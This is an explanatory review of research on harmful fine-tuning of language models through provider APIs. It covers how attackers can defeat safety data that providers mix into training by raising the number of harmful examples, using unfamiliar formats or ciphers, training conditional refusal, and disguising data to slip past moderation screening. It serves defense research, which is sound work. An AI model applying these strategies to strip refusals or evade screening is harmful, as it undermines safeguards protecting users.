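# Fine-tuning attacks designed to survive safety data added by the provider

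## How providers mix safety data into customer fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on a smaller, specialized set of examples. Several companies sell it as a service for language models while keeping the models' weights, the numbers that determine their behavior, secret. In customer fine-tuning, the customer supplies the examples, and the provider (the company that owns the model) runs the training on its own servers. Most uses are mundane. In *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates*, which announced customer fine-tuning for that model, OpenAI suggests teaching a model to always answer in German, keep to a brand's tone of voice or produce output in a fixed format.

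According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer writes example prompts with the answer it wants for each, uploads them as a file, picks a base model and starts the job. OpenAI trains the model and returns an identifier, which the customer uses to send prompts to the new model. The customer never sees the weights. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. OpenAI has since begun to wind down its service.

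These models refuse many harmful requests, such as those for working malware, because their developers trained them to refuse. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that this training shaped. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 that a customer's data could remove most of these refusals. One remedy they discussed was safety-data mixing, in which the provider adds safety data to the customer's job, even if the customer doesn't want it. Safety data consists of examples that pair harmful requests with refusals or other safe answers. They took the idea from Bianchi and colleagues, who had mixed such examples into the training of a model with no prior safety training. Qi and colleagues tried it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it made the model safer in every case but did not restore its original level of safety.

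### The training objective

In supervised fine-tuning, the standard method, training raises the probability that the model gives the answers in the file. Qi and colleagues write each example as a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user message u and a target answer a. Training then looks for weights θ that make the following sum, the loss, as small as possible over the m examples:

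L(θ) = −[log p(a₁ | s₁, u₁; θ) + … + log p(aₘ | sₘ, uₘ; θ)]

AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the documentation for Amazon's Nova models, calls this loss cross-entropy. A term is close to zero when the model already assigns the target answer a probability near one, and large when that probability is low. The probabilities are conditional on the prompt, so training teaches a mapping from prompts to answers. The answer can therefore come to depend on any feature of the prompt, such as its wording, template or language.

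Safety-data mixing adds a second term. Let L_customer be the average loss on the customer's examples and L_safety the average loss on the provider's safety data. The job then minimizes

L_mix(θ) = (1 − λ) · L_customer(θ) + λ · L_safety(θ)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the provider gives to safety. A provider can get the same effect by shuffling N safety examples in among the customer's m. If every example counts equally, λ is N/(N + m). A provider that always adds the same number of safety examples thus has a λ that shrinks as customers upload more, while a provider that holds λ fixed has to add safety data in proportion to the upload, and eventually has to repeat itself or write more.

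The customer controls its own dataset and a few settings. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI let them set only the number of epochs, which are complete passes over the data. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* also lists a learning-rate multiplier, which scales the size of each training step, and an adapter size, which affects how many parameters the job trains. The provider controls the rest of the training setup: the base model, the algorithm, the safety data and λ. It also decides whether to release the result. After training, the customer writes the prompts, which the formula does not include.

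### Why added refusals should help, and where their reach ends

Training moves the weights along the gradient, the direction of steepest change in the loss, and with mixing that gradient has two parts:

∇L_mix = (1 − λ) · ∇L_customer + λ · ∇L_safety

At the start of a fine-tuning job, the model already refuses most of the requests in the safety data, so its loss on those examples is small and they contribute little to the gradient. If the customer's examples begin to overwrite refusal, the loss on the safety examples rises, their gradient grows, and each further step moves the weights partway back.

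How well the added safety data protects the model depends on what the customer's data looks like. Suppose both contain the same harmful requests, with compliant answers in the customer's file and refusals in the safety data. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the weighted proportions in the data, so after enough training the model's refusal rate on these requests would be about equal to the weighted share of refusals. Real fine-tuning jobs are short and start from a model that refuses, so the two match only loosely. Still, the provider can make refusals prevail by giving the safety data more weight. The refusal rate can also change quite sharply as the weight changes, because testers often make the model choose its most probable next word every time, as Qi and colleagues did. A modest majority of refusals or compliant answers then determines nearly every response.

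The two losses stop conflicting once the customer's prompts look different from the provider's. Qi and colleagues point out that large neural networks can fit almost any training data. Such a network can bring both losses close to zero at once by complying with prompts that resemble the customer's and refusing those that resemble the provider's. This solution satisfies both terms, so no λ below 1 rules it out.

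The method's central limit is that the safety gradient acts directly only on inputs like those in the safety data. On other inputs, protection depends on how far the model generalizes from the refusals it was trained on, and the objective doesn't guarantee that it will generalize far. Coverage, meaning how closely the safety data resembles the requests the model must later refuse, therefore matters at least as much as quantity. Google gives similar advice to developers who tune Gemma, its family of downloadable models. It says safety examples should cover every content policy in every use case, such as question answering or summarization, and should vary in length, phrasing, tone, topic and complexity. Those developers want to make their own product safe, whereas a provider has the harder job of covering whatever an unknown customer may try after the safety data is fixed.

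A provider also can't simply raise λ, because any weight given to safety is taken away from the task the customer is paying for. Google warns that a model over-tuned for safety can lose other important capabilities. Qi and colleagues called for a thorough study of this trade-off but did not include one in their own work.

### Careless customers and adversaries

A model can lose its refusals during fine-tuning even when no one intends it. Qi and colleagues imagine a firm that tunes a model into a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original safety training to survive, and ends up with a tutor that gives harmful answers far outside its subject. After one pass over Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful answers to 31.8% of harmful test requests, up from 5.5%. With Dolly, a similar collection, the rate rose from 4.5% to 23.9%.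 Llama-2 started lower and rose to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly. The researchers suggest that the model may forget its earlier safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with keeping it harmless.

Mixing in safety data is well suited to the careless customer, who has not chosen its fine-tuning data with the safety data in mind. Later users also mostly send the model ordinary prompts, so the refusals only have to withstand drift that isn't aimed at gaps in the safety data.

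The threat model of Qi and colleagues assumes that the attacker wants a model that fulfils harmful requests and designs the training data, while the provider runs its default algorithm and keeps the weights hidden. Beyond these assumptions, the attacker may know or guess that the provider mixes in safety data, and can plan around it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Wang and Luan (2026), groups harmful fine-tuning with data poisoning, in which someone slips malicious samples into a training set. In harmful fine-tuning, though, the person who supplies the bad data is usually also the person who will prompt the finished model. That person can train a behavior that appears only on prompts nobody else would think to send.

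Four strategies follow from the mixed objective, and they can combine:

- The attacker can raise the dose, the number of harmful examples in the training set, until the customer's term outweighs the safety term.
- The attacker can move the harmful material into an unfamiliar format, meaning a surface form such as a template, task type, style or encoding that the safety data does not cover.
- The attacker can upload harmless-looking data, in which no single example appears unsafe on inspection, but which weakens refusal once the model trains on it.
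- The attacker can train conditional refusal, so that the model goes on refusing in settings like those of the safety data and complies in others.

Adding more harmful examples works directly against the gradient from the provider's safety data. Attacks that use unfamiliar formats or conditional refusal mostly leave that gradient unopposed and exploit the limited range of inputs it affects. When the attack data looks harmless, the provider may have no sign that the job needs extra safety data.

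### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfils. The rate depends heavily on who judges the responses and which requests they test.

Qi and colleagues wrote 330 test requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. They had GPT-4 read each answer alongside the policy and score it from 1 to 5 for harm. Their "harmfulness rate" counts only the answers that score 5, whereas a judge that checks only for refusals would also count an answer that scored 4 as a successful attack.

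Automatic tools for judging harm can give very different results. When the same researchers tested 100 harmful answers from their training data, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 21% of them, the toxicity detector Perspective flagged 17%, and another detector, Detoxify, flagged 27%. The GPT-4 judge gave all 100 the top harm score.

Scores also depend on the test conditions. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored from 0% to 5.5% on the 330 requests, and Qi and colleagues attribute the spread to the different system prompts they used. After fine-tuning on ordinary data, both models' safety weakened more on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other topics, so a test set with more requests on those topics would produce a higher score for the same model. An attack that scores 60% in one study is therefore not necessarily weaker than one that scores 80% in another.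 Comparisons within a study are much more reliable when the judge and requests stay the same before and after a change.

### What providers have disclosed

Providers mostly describe screening customers' training data and testing the fine-tuned model, rather than adding safety data. When OpenAI launched GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning, it said that it screened training data with its moderation service and a second system built on GPT-4. Its later guide adds a test of the fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories, and OpenAI blocks deployment if too many answers fail in any of them. Microsoft also screens the data and evaluates the tuned model before the customer can deploy it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the general practice as using classifiers to inspect the training data and reject files with too much flagged content.

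Other statements are too vague to show whether the provider mixes in safety data. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* says that the company's "fine-tuning technique" preserves the model family's low risk of harmful outputs, which could describe mixing or many other methods. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), which compares seven AI companies, says only that "safety mitigations are in place" for Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

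Amazon comes closest to mixing safety data into customers' fine-tuning. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) announced a service, opened in December 2025, that lets customers blend their own data with data that Amazon has curated. One category of Amazon's data, "responsible AI," includes safety scenarios. But the customer decides whether to mix and sets the proportions. In one of AWS's example recipes, customer data makes up half of the mix and responsible AI makes up 1% of the other half, or 0.5% of the whole. The example for Nova 2.0 with images and video has no responsible AI category. AWS presents mixing mainly as a way to keep the model from overfitting and from forgetting general skills, and it advises customers who care only about their own task to train without it. This optional mixing does very little to defend against a hostile customer, who can leave out the safety data.

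No provider appears to have publicly confirmed that it automatically adds safety data to customers' fine-tuning jobs. Some may do so without disclosing it, and outsiders would struggle to tell. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated some of its experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The results suggested that OpenAI had built in some protection, and the job log suggested that it had run a safety evaluation. The researchers could not say what else had happened during or after training, because OpenAI did not specify even the training method.

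The evidence on mixing comes from simulations in which researchers act as the provider. They mix safety examples with ordinary or adversarial data, then either train a downloadable model themselves or upload the mix to a commercial service. Qi and colleagues used a commercial service, with safety data that Bianchi and colleagues had released. A real provider could use far more safety data, written for its own model and kept secret from attackers, so success rates in simulations are a poor guide to how well any particular service would resist attack. Simulations are better for showing which changes in the data make the defense fail, because the researchers know exactly what is in the mix.

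## 2023: raising the number of harmful examples

Researchers first used safety data to teach refusal to models that had never learned it. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's first LLaMA models and Falcon, another downloadable model, on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. The safety prompts came from questions that paid workers had used to try to get harmful answers from an Anthropic model. GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrased the questions as instructions and wrote safe answers, most of them refusals.

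Without safety data, the tuned LLaMA gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding just 100 safety examples began to lower an automatic harmfulness score, and adding 500 to 1,000, about 2% to 5% of the training mix, lowered it substantially. Scores on three standard question-answering tests barely changed. With 2,000 safety examples, however, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing weeds.

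The training data contained no harmful examples added to counteract the refusals, and Bianchi and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks on the finished models. Their figure of a few percent is an estimate of how much safety data it takes to teach refusal when no attacker is working against it.

### One hundred harmful examples

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for five epochs on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, then repeated the fine-tuning with some of Bianchi and colleagues' safety data mixed in. They did the same with the Alpaca dataset in place of the harmful examples. The table gives the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers given the top harm score, with the number of safety examples in parentheses.

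| | 100 harmful examples | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.8% | 5.5% |
| No safety data | 91.8% | 31.8% |
| Small amount | 72.1% (10) | 21.8% (250) |
| Medium amount | 26.4% (50) | 19.7% (500) |
| Large amount | 23.0% (100) | 22.1% (1,000) |

The first 50 refusals added to the harmful examples lowered the rate by 65.4 percentage points, and the next 50 lowered it by only 3.4 more. At 50, refusals made up a third of the mix, so a model that matched the proportions in its training data would still have complied about two thirds of the time. The refusals therefore had more effect than their share of the data would predict, which makes sense for a model that already refused harmful requests before fine-tuning.

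Adding refusals never brought the rate close to its level before fine-tuning. With as many refusals as harmful examples, the model still gave the worst kind of answer to about 76 of the 330 requests, up from 6. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the type of training. The original model had learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, whereas mixing in refusals only trains the model to imitate them.

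With Alpaca, mixing undid less than half of the damage, and the rate rose slightly, by about eight test requests, between 500 and 1,000 safety examples. The table has one figure per setting and no spread across repeated runs, so this rise may well be noise. Still, quadrupling the safety data from 250 to 1,000 examples brought no measurable improvement.

These figures are out of date, since they come from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and a screening system that let all 100 harmful examples through. The researchers told OpenAI about their results before publishing, and expected that it might change its safeguards in response. The overall pattern has lasted, with a large gain at first and then a plateau well above the starting point.

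Qi and colleagues also gave the defense an advantage by drawing their harmful examples from the same Anthropic collection that Bianchi and colleagues had used for their safety prompts. The refusals therefore covered the attacker's requests about as well as a provider could hope for.

### Competing gradients on similar inputs

A little calculus takes the contest between the customer's gradient and the provider's down to single examples. Let ℓ(o) be the model's loss on a refusal of some new harmful request o, so that a lower loss means a likelier refusal. One training step on a batch of B examples, with learning rate η, changes that loss by approximately

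Δℓ(o) ≈ −(η/B) · [∇ℓ(o)·∇ℓ(1) + … + ∇ℓ(o)·∇ℓ(B)]

where ∇ℓ(i) is the gradient of the loss on training example i. Each product is positive if learning example i also makes the refusal likelier, and negative if it makes the refusal less likely. A sample refusal of a similar request contributes a positive term and a compliant answer to a similar request contributes a negative one. The terms add up, which is why the dose matters, and why a provider can offset harmful examples with refusals.

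Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) break a product of this kind into factors in *Antibody*. One factor measures how much the model's outputs on the two examples depend on the same weights. Another measures how far the model's current prediction is from the answer in the training example.

The similarity factor is why coverage matters. The other factor would explain the plateau, since refusals the model already gives confidently add almost nothing to the gradient, so a provider gains little by adding more of them. An experiment by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, supports this. They divided harmful requests into those a model already refused and those it answered, and paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. On all three models they tried, training on the requests the model had been answering gave better protection.

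Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same product to filter customer data in *GradShield*. They score each example by comparing the update it would cause with the direction that makes the model more likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with a refusal. Examples whose updates point the opposite way get high scores. They prove that, for small learning rates, the score approximates how much safer the model would have been without that example. In a job with 1,000 ordinary and 100 harmful examples, removing the high-scoring ones cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 98% to 1%. This is good evidence that individual harmful gradients cause the damage and that a provider can locate them.

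Mixing did far worse in the same job, lowering the attack success rate only from 98% to 93%. When Hu and colleagues replaced the 100 harmful examples with 100 milder ones, the rate was 16% without any defense and zero with mixing. The number of harmful examples is therefore only a rough guide to an attack's strength, because some examples weaken a model's safeguards much more than others.

### Scaling the safety data with the job

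The obvious way for a provider to counter a larger number of harmful examples is to add more safety data in proportion to the size of the upload. This should help against attacks involving familiar harmful requests, and Qi and colleagues' table suggests that it does.

But the provider knows only the size of the upload, not how much of it is harmful, and the attacker can freely change that fraction. In *SPARD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a share of safety data that was too small to stop the attack. They fine-tuned two open models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and injected harmful examples equal to 10% of the task data. Randomly chosen safety examples amounting to 3% of the job lowered the average attack success rate from 87.9% to 73.6% on Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 91.4% to 82.0% on Llama-3.2-3B. With a science quiz in place of the math problems, the rate on Qwen-2.5-7B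 went from 40.3% to 41.7%, so the safety data gave no protection.

Harmful examples outnumbered refusals by about three to one in these jobs. Because a customer's file could contain only harmful examples, a provider could guarantee at least equal numbers only by adding one safety example for every example uploaded. Chen and colleagues found that the 3% mix lengthened training by 2.9%. At that rate, one-for-one mixing would roughly double the training time of every job, including those from honest customers. Even with equal numbers, GPT-3.5 Turbo was still at 23%.

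More safety data can also make a model less safe. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on seven ordinary tasks, among them medical questions, coding and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The outcome depended heavily on which public safety dataset they drew from. These are the average attack success rates:

| Model | Task data only | With Aegis | With BeaverTails |
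|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 20.2% | 7.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.1% | 13.8% | 50.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 37.8% | 88.3% |

They then varied the proportion of safety data in the math task. Safety got worse as the share of BeaverTails data grew. A small amount of Aegis data cut attack success sharply, but adding more sometimes raised it again.

Zhang and colleagues blame the BeaverTails result on noisy examples. In one case, a reference answer in the safety data goes along with a request to slip an insect into someone's food, which the model had refused before fine-tuning. Training on such an example pushes the model toward compliance, so a provider that scales up such a dataset adds more harmful examples itself. For the Aegis result, they suggest that a narrow selection of examples may lead the model to overfit to a few kinds of risk, but they did not test this separately.

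The customers in these experiments were harmless, so the sweeps don't measure how well mixing in safety data works against an attacker. They are evidence against the idea that a provider can make a model safe just by adding more safety examples. Which examples it picks can matter more than how many. With the same number of Aegis examples, Llama3-8B had an attack success rate of 7.5% when the researchers chose them at random, 53.7% when they chose those with the longest answers, and 4.3% when they used their own method. That method favors requests where the model's current answer falls furthest short of the reference refusal.

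Chen and colleagues similarly found that choosing safety examples that more closely resembled the customer's data cut attack success from 68.8% to 11.4%, as the similarity factor in the gradient would predict. Attack success rose to 16.6% when the examples were nearly identical to the customer's, probably because they then covered too few kinds of harm. Their full method worked best when safety data made up 3% to 5% of the fine-tuning data, and larger shares made it slightly worse.

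That method also changes how the job uses the safety data. After each step on the customer's examples, it checks the loss on a safety example and, if the loss exceeds a set limit, takes a corrective step to lower it. Even with randomly chosen safety data, this cut attack success on Qwen-2.5-7B to 15.9%, compared with 73.6% for plain mixing with the same 3%. This improves on scaling the safety data with the size of the file, because the weight on safety in effect rises only when the customer's data begins to erode refusal.

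Heavy mixing harms honest customers mainly by causing needless refusals. Task accuracy barely fell in any of these studies, and in Zhang and colleagues' comparison it generally changed by no more than about two percentage points. But in their ratio sweeps, the safer models generally refused harmless requests more often, as Bianchi and colleagues had also found in 2023. A provider that sets its safety share high enough for the worst upload it can imagine imposes these extra refusals on all its customers.

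### Varying the harmful share in 2026

Several studies from 2026 measure how well defenses work as the harmful share of the data grows. Nguyen and colleagues, and Lu, Sha and colleagues in *Safety Anchor* (2026), both kept the file at 1,000 examples and raised the harmful share. Both also tested Lisa, an earlier defense closely related to mixing. Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, and penalizes moving the weights too far in either phase. The scores below are the percentage of answers that a moderation model classed as harmful.

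| Study and model | Harmful share | No defense | Lisa | Study's own defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 5% | 10.7 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| | 25% | 27.9 | 8.2 | 1.3 |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 67.9 | 52.0 | 4.1 |
| | 30% | 74.3 | 60.6 | 7.3 |

Lisa seems to protect well in the upper half of the table and poorly in the lower half. The studies used different models, tasks and test requests, so the gap is little evidence of which assessment is right. In every study, the safety data helps, but the protection weakens as the share of harmful examples rises.

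The two new defenses resist attacks much better, and neither relies on adding more refusals. Nguyen and colleagues first prepare the model so that harmful examples produce small gradients, then give less weight to any customer example whose answer has a low probability under the model compared with a refusal. Lu and colleagues penalize the model if its final internal state on a few harmful requests, just before it outputs its next word, drifts from that of the original model.

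Lu and colleagues also show why limits on how far the weights may move can fail against persistent training. In one run, they kept the weights within a small distance of the original model's. Between steps 60 and 600, that distance stayed almost constant, but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73 because the optimizer found other weights within the limit that made the model comply.

When the fine-tuning file has a fixed size, adding harmful examples also raises their share of the file. Nguyen and colleagues separated the two by keeping the harmful share at 20% and enlarging the file. The model became less safe as the file grew, which suggests that the number of harmful examples matters independently of their share. However, larger files also mean more training steps, which could explain part of the effect. Other researchers have since found that the number matters more than the share when the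 bad behavior depends on a particular feature of the prompt.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, distinguish most clearly between accidents and attacks. Their defense doesn't use safety data. They damaged six open models with harmful fine-tuning, then copied the original model's internal state into the damaged one, one layer at a time, to see where refusal came back. Refusal returned abruptly at a certain depth. They froze every layer up to that depth, so that fine-tuning could not change them, and ran the attack again.

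With 100 harmful examples, freezing layers failed on all six models, and refusal stayed close to zero. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the first 18 of 32 layers frozen, training damaged refusal in the remaining layers instead, and the point at which refusal could be restored moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28.

The same freeze helped when only a small share of the training data was harmful. With 5% harmful examples, the Llama model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with 92% to 96% before fine-tuning, and it also learned the customer's task. With a larger harmful share, refusal fell to between 8% and 14%. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing protects a customer whose data is slightly contaminated by accident, but doesn't protect against someone who chooses how much of the data is harmful.

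The same reasoning applies to any fixed amount of safety data. A provider can estimate how much harmful material turns up by accident in ordinary uploads and set its share of safety data to match, but an attacker can include more harmful examples than that share was set to handle. Attackers can also do this on commercial systems, though the exact points at which the defense fails may not carry over, because the models in these 2026 studies are small and open, with 14 billion parameters at most.

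Adding more harmful examples has a drawback for the attacker, however, because the provider might detect any that are openly harmful. In Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning job with 100 harmful examples, filtering with OpenAI's moderation service left attack success at 75%, while filtering with Llama Guard, an open classifier for unsafe text, reduced it from 98% to 7%. An attacker who expects the provider to both screen the data and mix in safety examples therefore has good reason to disguise the harmful examples instead of adding more.

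## 2024–2025: refusals that fail in other formats and encodings

Even when safety data covers similar content, a model trained on it can still comply with a harmful request written in a different format. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, using harmless customer data. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, mixed with 2,483 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues. Most of these examples are single sentences that ask directly for help with something harmful.

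Two of their test sets contain similarly blunt requests. One has 520 from AdvBench, a public collection, and the other, DirectHarm4, has 400 that they assembled from four topics on which fine-tuned models tend to do badly. For a third set, GSM-Danger, they used GPT-4 to write 100 requests that begin like a math problem and end by asking for something harmful. GPT-4 also scored the answers for harm, and only those with the top score counted as successful attacks.

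The table gives attack success rates for three prompt templates, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. Each model used the same template in training and testing.

| Template | Test set | Original model | Math only | Math and safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal chat | DirectHarm4 | 2.75% | 11.00% | 0.25% |
| | GSM-Danger | 4% | 22% | 14% |
| Alpaca-style chat | DirectHarm4 | 4.75% | 46.42% | 1.25% |
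| | GSM-Danger | 4% | 41% | 13% |
| Chat with safety prompt | DirectHarm4 | 0.75% | 15.75% | 2.50% |
| | GSM-Danger | 0% | 38% | 12% |

On direct requests, the safety data undid nearly all the damage, and no AdvBench attacks succeeded against any of the three models. On requests that combined math with harmful content, it cut successful attacks by between a third and two thirds, but 12% to 14% still succeeded, compared with 0% to 4% for the original model.

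All 100 combined requests begin as math problems and end with the same request, which Lyu and colleagues took from AdvBench, for a social media post that encourages dangerous behavior such as drunk driving. The models trained with safety data gave top-scoring harmful answers to 12 to 14 of the combined requests, but not to the plain AdvBench request. Since the harmful content barely changed, the most likely explanation is that the safety data didn't cover requests in this format. The combined requests also resembled the customer's data more than the provider's, so the customer's gradient was strongest on them and the safety gradient was weak.

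The increase appeared with all three templates, which is good evidence that refusals can fail in a new format. But the test covers only one kind of harm and the results come from a single run, so 12% to 14% is not an estimate of how often refusals fail in general.

### Changing the prompt template

Lyu and colleagues also varied the template without adding any safety data. One of their templates contains a safety prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model to be helpful but avoid harmful answers. The table shows attack success on DirectHarm4 after fine-tuning Llama 2-Chat on math problems, averaged over three runs. (For the model trained and tested with the safety prompt, the researchers report 18.08% here and 15.75% in their comparison with safety data.)

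| Template in training | Tested with minimal chat | Tested with Alpaca-style chat | Tested with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal chat | 11.00% | 20.50% | 1.08% |
| Alpaca-style chat | 8.08% | 46.42% | 1.00% |
| Chat with safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.92% | 18.08% |

In every column, the model was least safe when it had been trained with the template used in the test. The math problems were the same throughout, so part of what the model lost was its tendency to refuse in that particular template. But changing the template is not enough to make a model safe. The model trained with the minimal template became less safe when the researchers switched it to the Alpaca-style one.

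They recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one when people use the model. Compared with using the safety prompt in both training and testing, doing this with the minimal template in training lowered attack success from 18% to about 1%, but it also lowered the share of math problems solved from 33.5% to 30.0%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same change lowered attack success from 27.0% to 4.5%.

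The safety prompt also helped in the format that the safety data had failed to cover. On the combined math requests, a model trained with the minimal template and tested with the safety prompt had an attack success rate of 5% without safety data and 4% with it. When the model was trained with the Alpaca-style template instead, the rate was 1% in both cases. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the model can combine what it learned in one template with the safety instructions in another, but they say the mechanism is not well understood.

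The remedy depends on who controls the prompt. The researchers assume that a well-meaning company fine-tunes the model, chooses the template and makes everyone else use it. A hostile customer would leave the safety prompt out. The provider could insert one on its own servers, but a customer who knew or guessed its wording could include it in the training data, and training with the safety prompt is what made it ineffective in the table. When the researchers switched to a different safety prompt after fine-tuning, they still found a noticeable loss of safety.

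Later tests found that a safety prompt at test time worked unevenly, even for honest customers. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned newer models on harmless instructions that all asked for the same style of answer, then tested them on harmful requests in that style. When the style was a news story, attack success on Llama-3.1-8B rose by 34 percentage points without a defense and by 17 with the safety prompt. On Qwen2.5-3B, it rose by about 40 points with or without the prompt.

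### Safety data that resembles the customer's task

A provider can also make its safety data resemble the customer's data. In *Do as I do (Safely)*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) used a language model to rewrite generic safety examples in the format and style of each uploaded dataset. They tested this on ordinary question-answering datasets and on versions they had altered to weaken refusal while looking harmless. OpenAI's moderation service flagged at most 0.61% of the examples in any of these datasets.

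One experiment used GPT-3.5 Turbo and a dataset of questions about everyday physical common sense, with safety data at a mixing rate of 10%. These are the attack success rates:

| Customer data | No safety data | Generic safety data | Matching safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| First altered version | 56.0% | 23.9% | 0.0% |
| Second altered version | 29.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
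| Third altered version | 28.3% | 12.1% | 0.0% |

Whether the safety data matched the customer's data mattered more than how much of it was added. On Llama-2-7B, a mix with 1% matching safety data usually kept attack success below 5%. Against the most resistant version of the customer's data, attack success stayed above 40% even when generic safety data made up half the mix. When the researchers combined all three altered versions in one file, generic safety data raised attack success on one test set from 7.5% to 27.9%, while matching data reduced it to zero.

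Other researchers have only partly reproduced the advantage of matching. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of seven ordinary tasks, rewriting beat randomly chosen safety data for all three models and both safety datasets. But matching can't fix bad examples, such as those in the noisy BeaverTails data. With that dataset, rewriting lowered the average attack success rate on Llama3-8B from 59.2% to 20.5%, which is about the same as the rate with no safety data.

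Xiao and colleagues found that the rewriting method did roughly as well as generic data, but stricter matching did much better. They put the customer's style instruction into 50 safety examples and mixed these with 10,000 training instructions. The table shows the change in attack success on Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, for harmful requests in the style of the training data.

| Style of training data | No safety data | Generic | Rewritten by Eiras and colleagues' method | Same style instruction |
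|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −2.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | +22.4 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | +7.3 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | +8.6 | −8.6 |

The two studies may differ because a language model that rewrites an example freely can leave out the feature that the customer's training has linked to compliance. In these experiments that feature was the style instruction, which the stricter method always included. Generic data was enough for lists but not for poems, so a provider can't assume that a defense tested in one format will work in another.

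Original safety training leaves such gaps too, and customer fine-tuning widens them. Xiao and colleagues took 2,134 harmful requests from seven public test sets and removed any wording that only specified a style, such as an instruction to make a list. Of the 36 models they tested, 32 fulfilled more of the requests with the style wording than without it.

Matching has drawbacks. The provider may have to rewrite its whole safety dataset for every job. Eiras and colleagues also found that their method generally made models refuse more harmless requests than the alternatives did, although still fewer than the original Llama-2. Matching also lets the customer's file influence the provider's safety data. The researchers warn that an attacker could design examples that cause the rewriting model to produce safety data with the wrong format or even harmful answers.

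### Why a model can read an encoding but not refuse in it

All of these formats use readable English. An encoding replaces ordinary text with another representation, which can preserve a request's meaning while removing nearly every surface feature the request shares with the safety data.

A language model learns to read many notations because doing so helps it predict text, and fine-tuning can teach it new ones in much the same way. It learns to refuse from a far smaller set of examples, written almost entirely in ordinary language. A model that can read an encoded request therefore may not refuse it, even if it would refuse the same request in ordinary language.

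Some refusal does carry over. In an experiment on two open models in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), learning an encoding by itself only slightly increased harmful answers to encoded requests. But if the customer's data weakens this refusal, the provider's plain-English safety examples do little to maintain it.

*Covert Malicious Finetuning* (Halawi et al., 2024) showed that a customer can fine-tune GPT-4 to fulfil encoded harmful requests while still refusing plain-language ones, using training examples that each look harmless individually.

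More capable models may be more exposed to cipher attacks. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* compared Llama models of different sizes on a science quiz, in plain text and in an encoding the models had learned. The 8-billion-parameter model reasoned poorly in the encoding, but the gap between plain-text and encoded scores shrank as models grew. The researchers therefore ran their main experiments on a 70-billion-parameter model. They did not know whether the trend would hold for stronger models and harder tasks, and recommended that developers keep checking.

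### Whether safety data could cover every format

A provider cannot feasibly write refusals in every format a customer might use, because there are too many combinations. If a format has k independent features, such as language, layout and task type, and each has c options, there are cᵏ formats. Ten features with ten options each give ten billion formats, not counting encodings, and an attacker can always invent new encodings.

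In practice, the provider doesn't need safety data in every format. Experiments by Lyu and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues suggest that refusals weaken most in formats like those in the customer's file, which the provider has. This is why matching the safety data to the file's format works, and it makes coverage manageable, though expensive, for readable formats.

Encoded data breaks the method at its first step. To write a matching refusal, the provider has to recognize that the data is encoded, decode it and write new text in the same encoding. A general-purpose rewriting model can't be expected to handle an encoding that the customer made up. The provider also can't reject everything it can't read, because honest customers train models on specialized notation too.

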